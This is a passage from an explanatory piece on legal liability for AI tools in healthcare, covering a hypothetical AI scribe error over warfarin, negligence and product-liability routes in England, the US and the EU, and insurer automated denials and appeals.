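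In England, the patient would probably sue the practice for negligence. The GP heard her say that she had stopped taking warfarin, and should have caught the mistake by reading the note carefully. The colleague might have noticed that nobody had prescribed it for months. By allowing 20 seconds per note, the practice made such an oversight much more likely, so she could also argue that it organised the work negligently.

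If she wins, the state-backed indemnity scheme for general practice would normally pay. The scheme could seek a contribution from the developer if, for example, the developer knew that its software often dropped the word "stopped" and did nothing about it. If a court held the developer 30 per cent responsible, its share would be £30,000. But if the contract makes the practice responsible for all losses from notes it has approved, the developer may pay nothing.

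| Place | Whom the patient would probably sue | What she has to prove | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | The practice | Careless review or prescribing that caused the bleed | State-backed indemnity scheme |
| United States | The doctors and the practice, perhaps the developer too | Malpractice; a defect or carelessness to recover from the developer | Malpractice insurer, probably |
| EU, if the new directive covers the scribe | The developer, the practice or both | A defect that caused the bleed, with no need to show that the developer was careless | Whichever she sues successfully; the developer owes the full amount if liable |

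Even in the EU, the developer could argue in its defence that a scribe which makes occasional mistakes isn't defective, because the instructions tell doctors to check every note. The patient could reply that it's foreseeable that doctors will skim the notes, and that the software should have highlighted any change to a medicine. Under the directive, courts must consider both the instructions and reasonably foreseeable use, so different courts might reach different conclusions.

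The outcome may depend on which records the practice kept. A recording could prove that the patient said she had stopped, and the log could show how long the GP had the draft open. If the practice has deleted both, the only evidence may be a signed note and two people's memories. The signature would then count heavily against the GP, although it is weak evidence of why the error happened.

### How often the levers work

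Courts have decided very little so far. UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna face class actions over automated denials, and none of the cases has gone to trial. Texas's settlement with Pieces included no fine. Most of the state laws took effect in 2025 or 2026, and the EU directive excludes products placed on the market before it applies. It is unknown whether any of this has reduced harm to patients.

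Appeals are far more common than lawsuits. In 2023, Medicare Advantage plans denied 3.2 million prior authorisation requests. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of these denials, and plans reversed more than 80 per cent of those. Plans therefore reversed at least 307,000 denials, but about 2.8 million went unchallenged. An insurer that knows most patients won't appeal can save money by denying requests first and reviewing them properly only on appeal.

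Medicare's rule improves oversight directly, provided CMS enforces it, because the plan has to reassess the patient before it stops paying. Lawsuits usually begin after the harm, but they can change later behaviour, and the UnitedHealth case has already forced the company to disclose how it oversees its AI. Lawsuits are also slow. A trial in that case would begin in late 2027 at the earliest, over a tool introduced in 2019.

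The threat of a lawsuit may also be too weak to make a practice review notes carefully. In the earlier example of 10,000 AI scribe notes, spending 60 seconds on each instead of 20 took 111 more hours and caught 60 more errors. At £100 an hour, the extra time costs £11,100. If one of those errors would have caused £50,000 of harm, the extra review is worthwhile for patients. But if only one injured patient in ten wins compensation, the average saving in payouts is £5,000, so a practice that considered only its legal costs would stick to 20 seconds. An English practice whose claims the state pays would save even less.

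A duty that applies before anyone is hurt doesn't depend on a patient discovering an error and suing. Regulators could require practices to check a random sample of signed notes against recordings every three months and publish the error rate. Insurers and health services could pay practices for the time this takes and withhold payment from those that don't do it.
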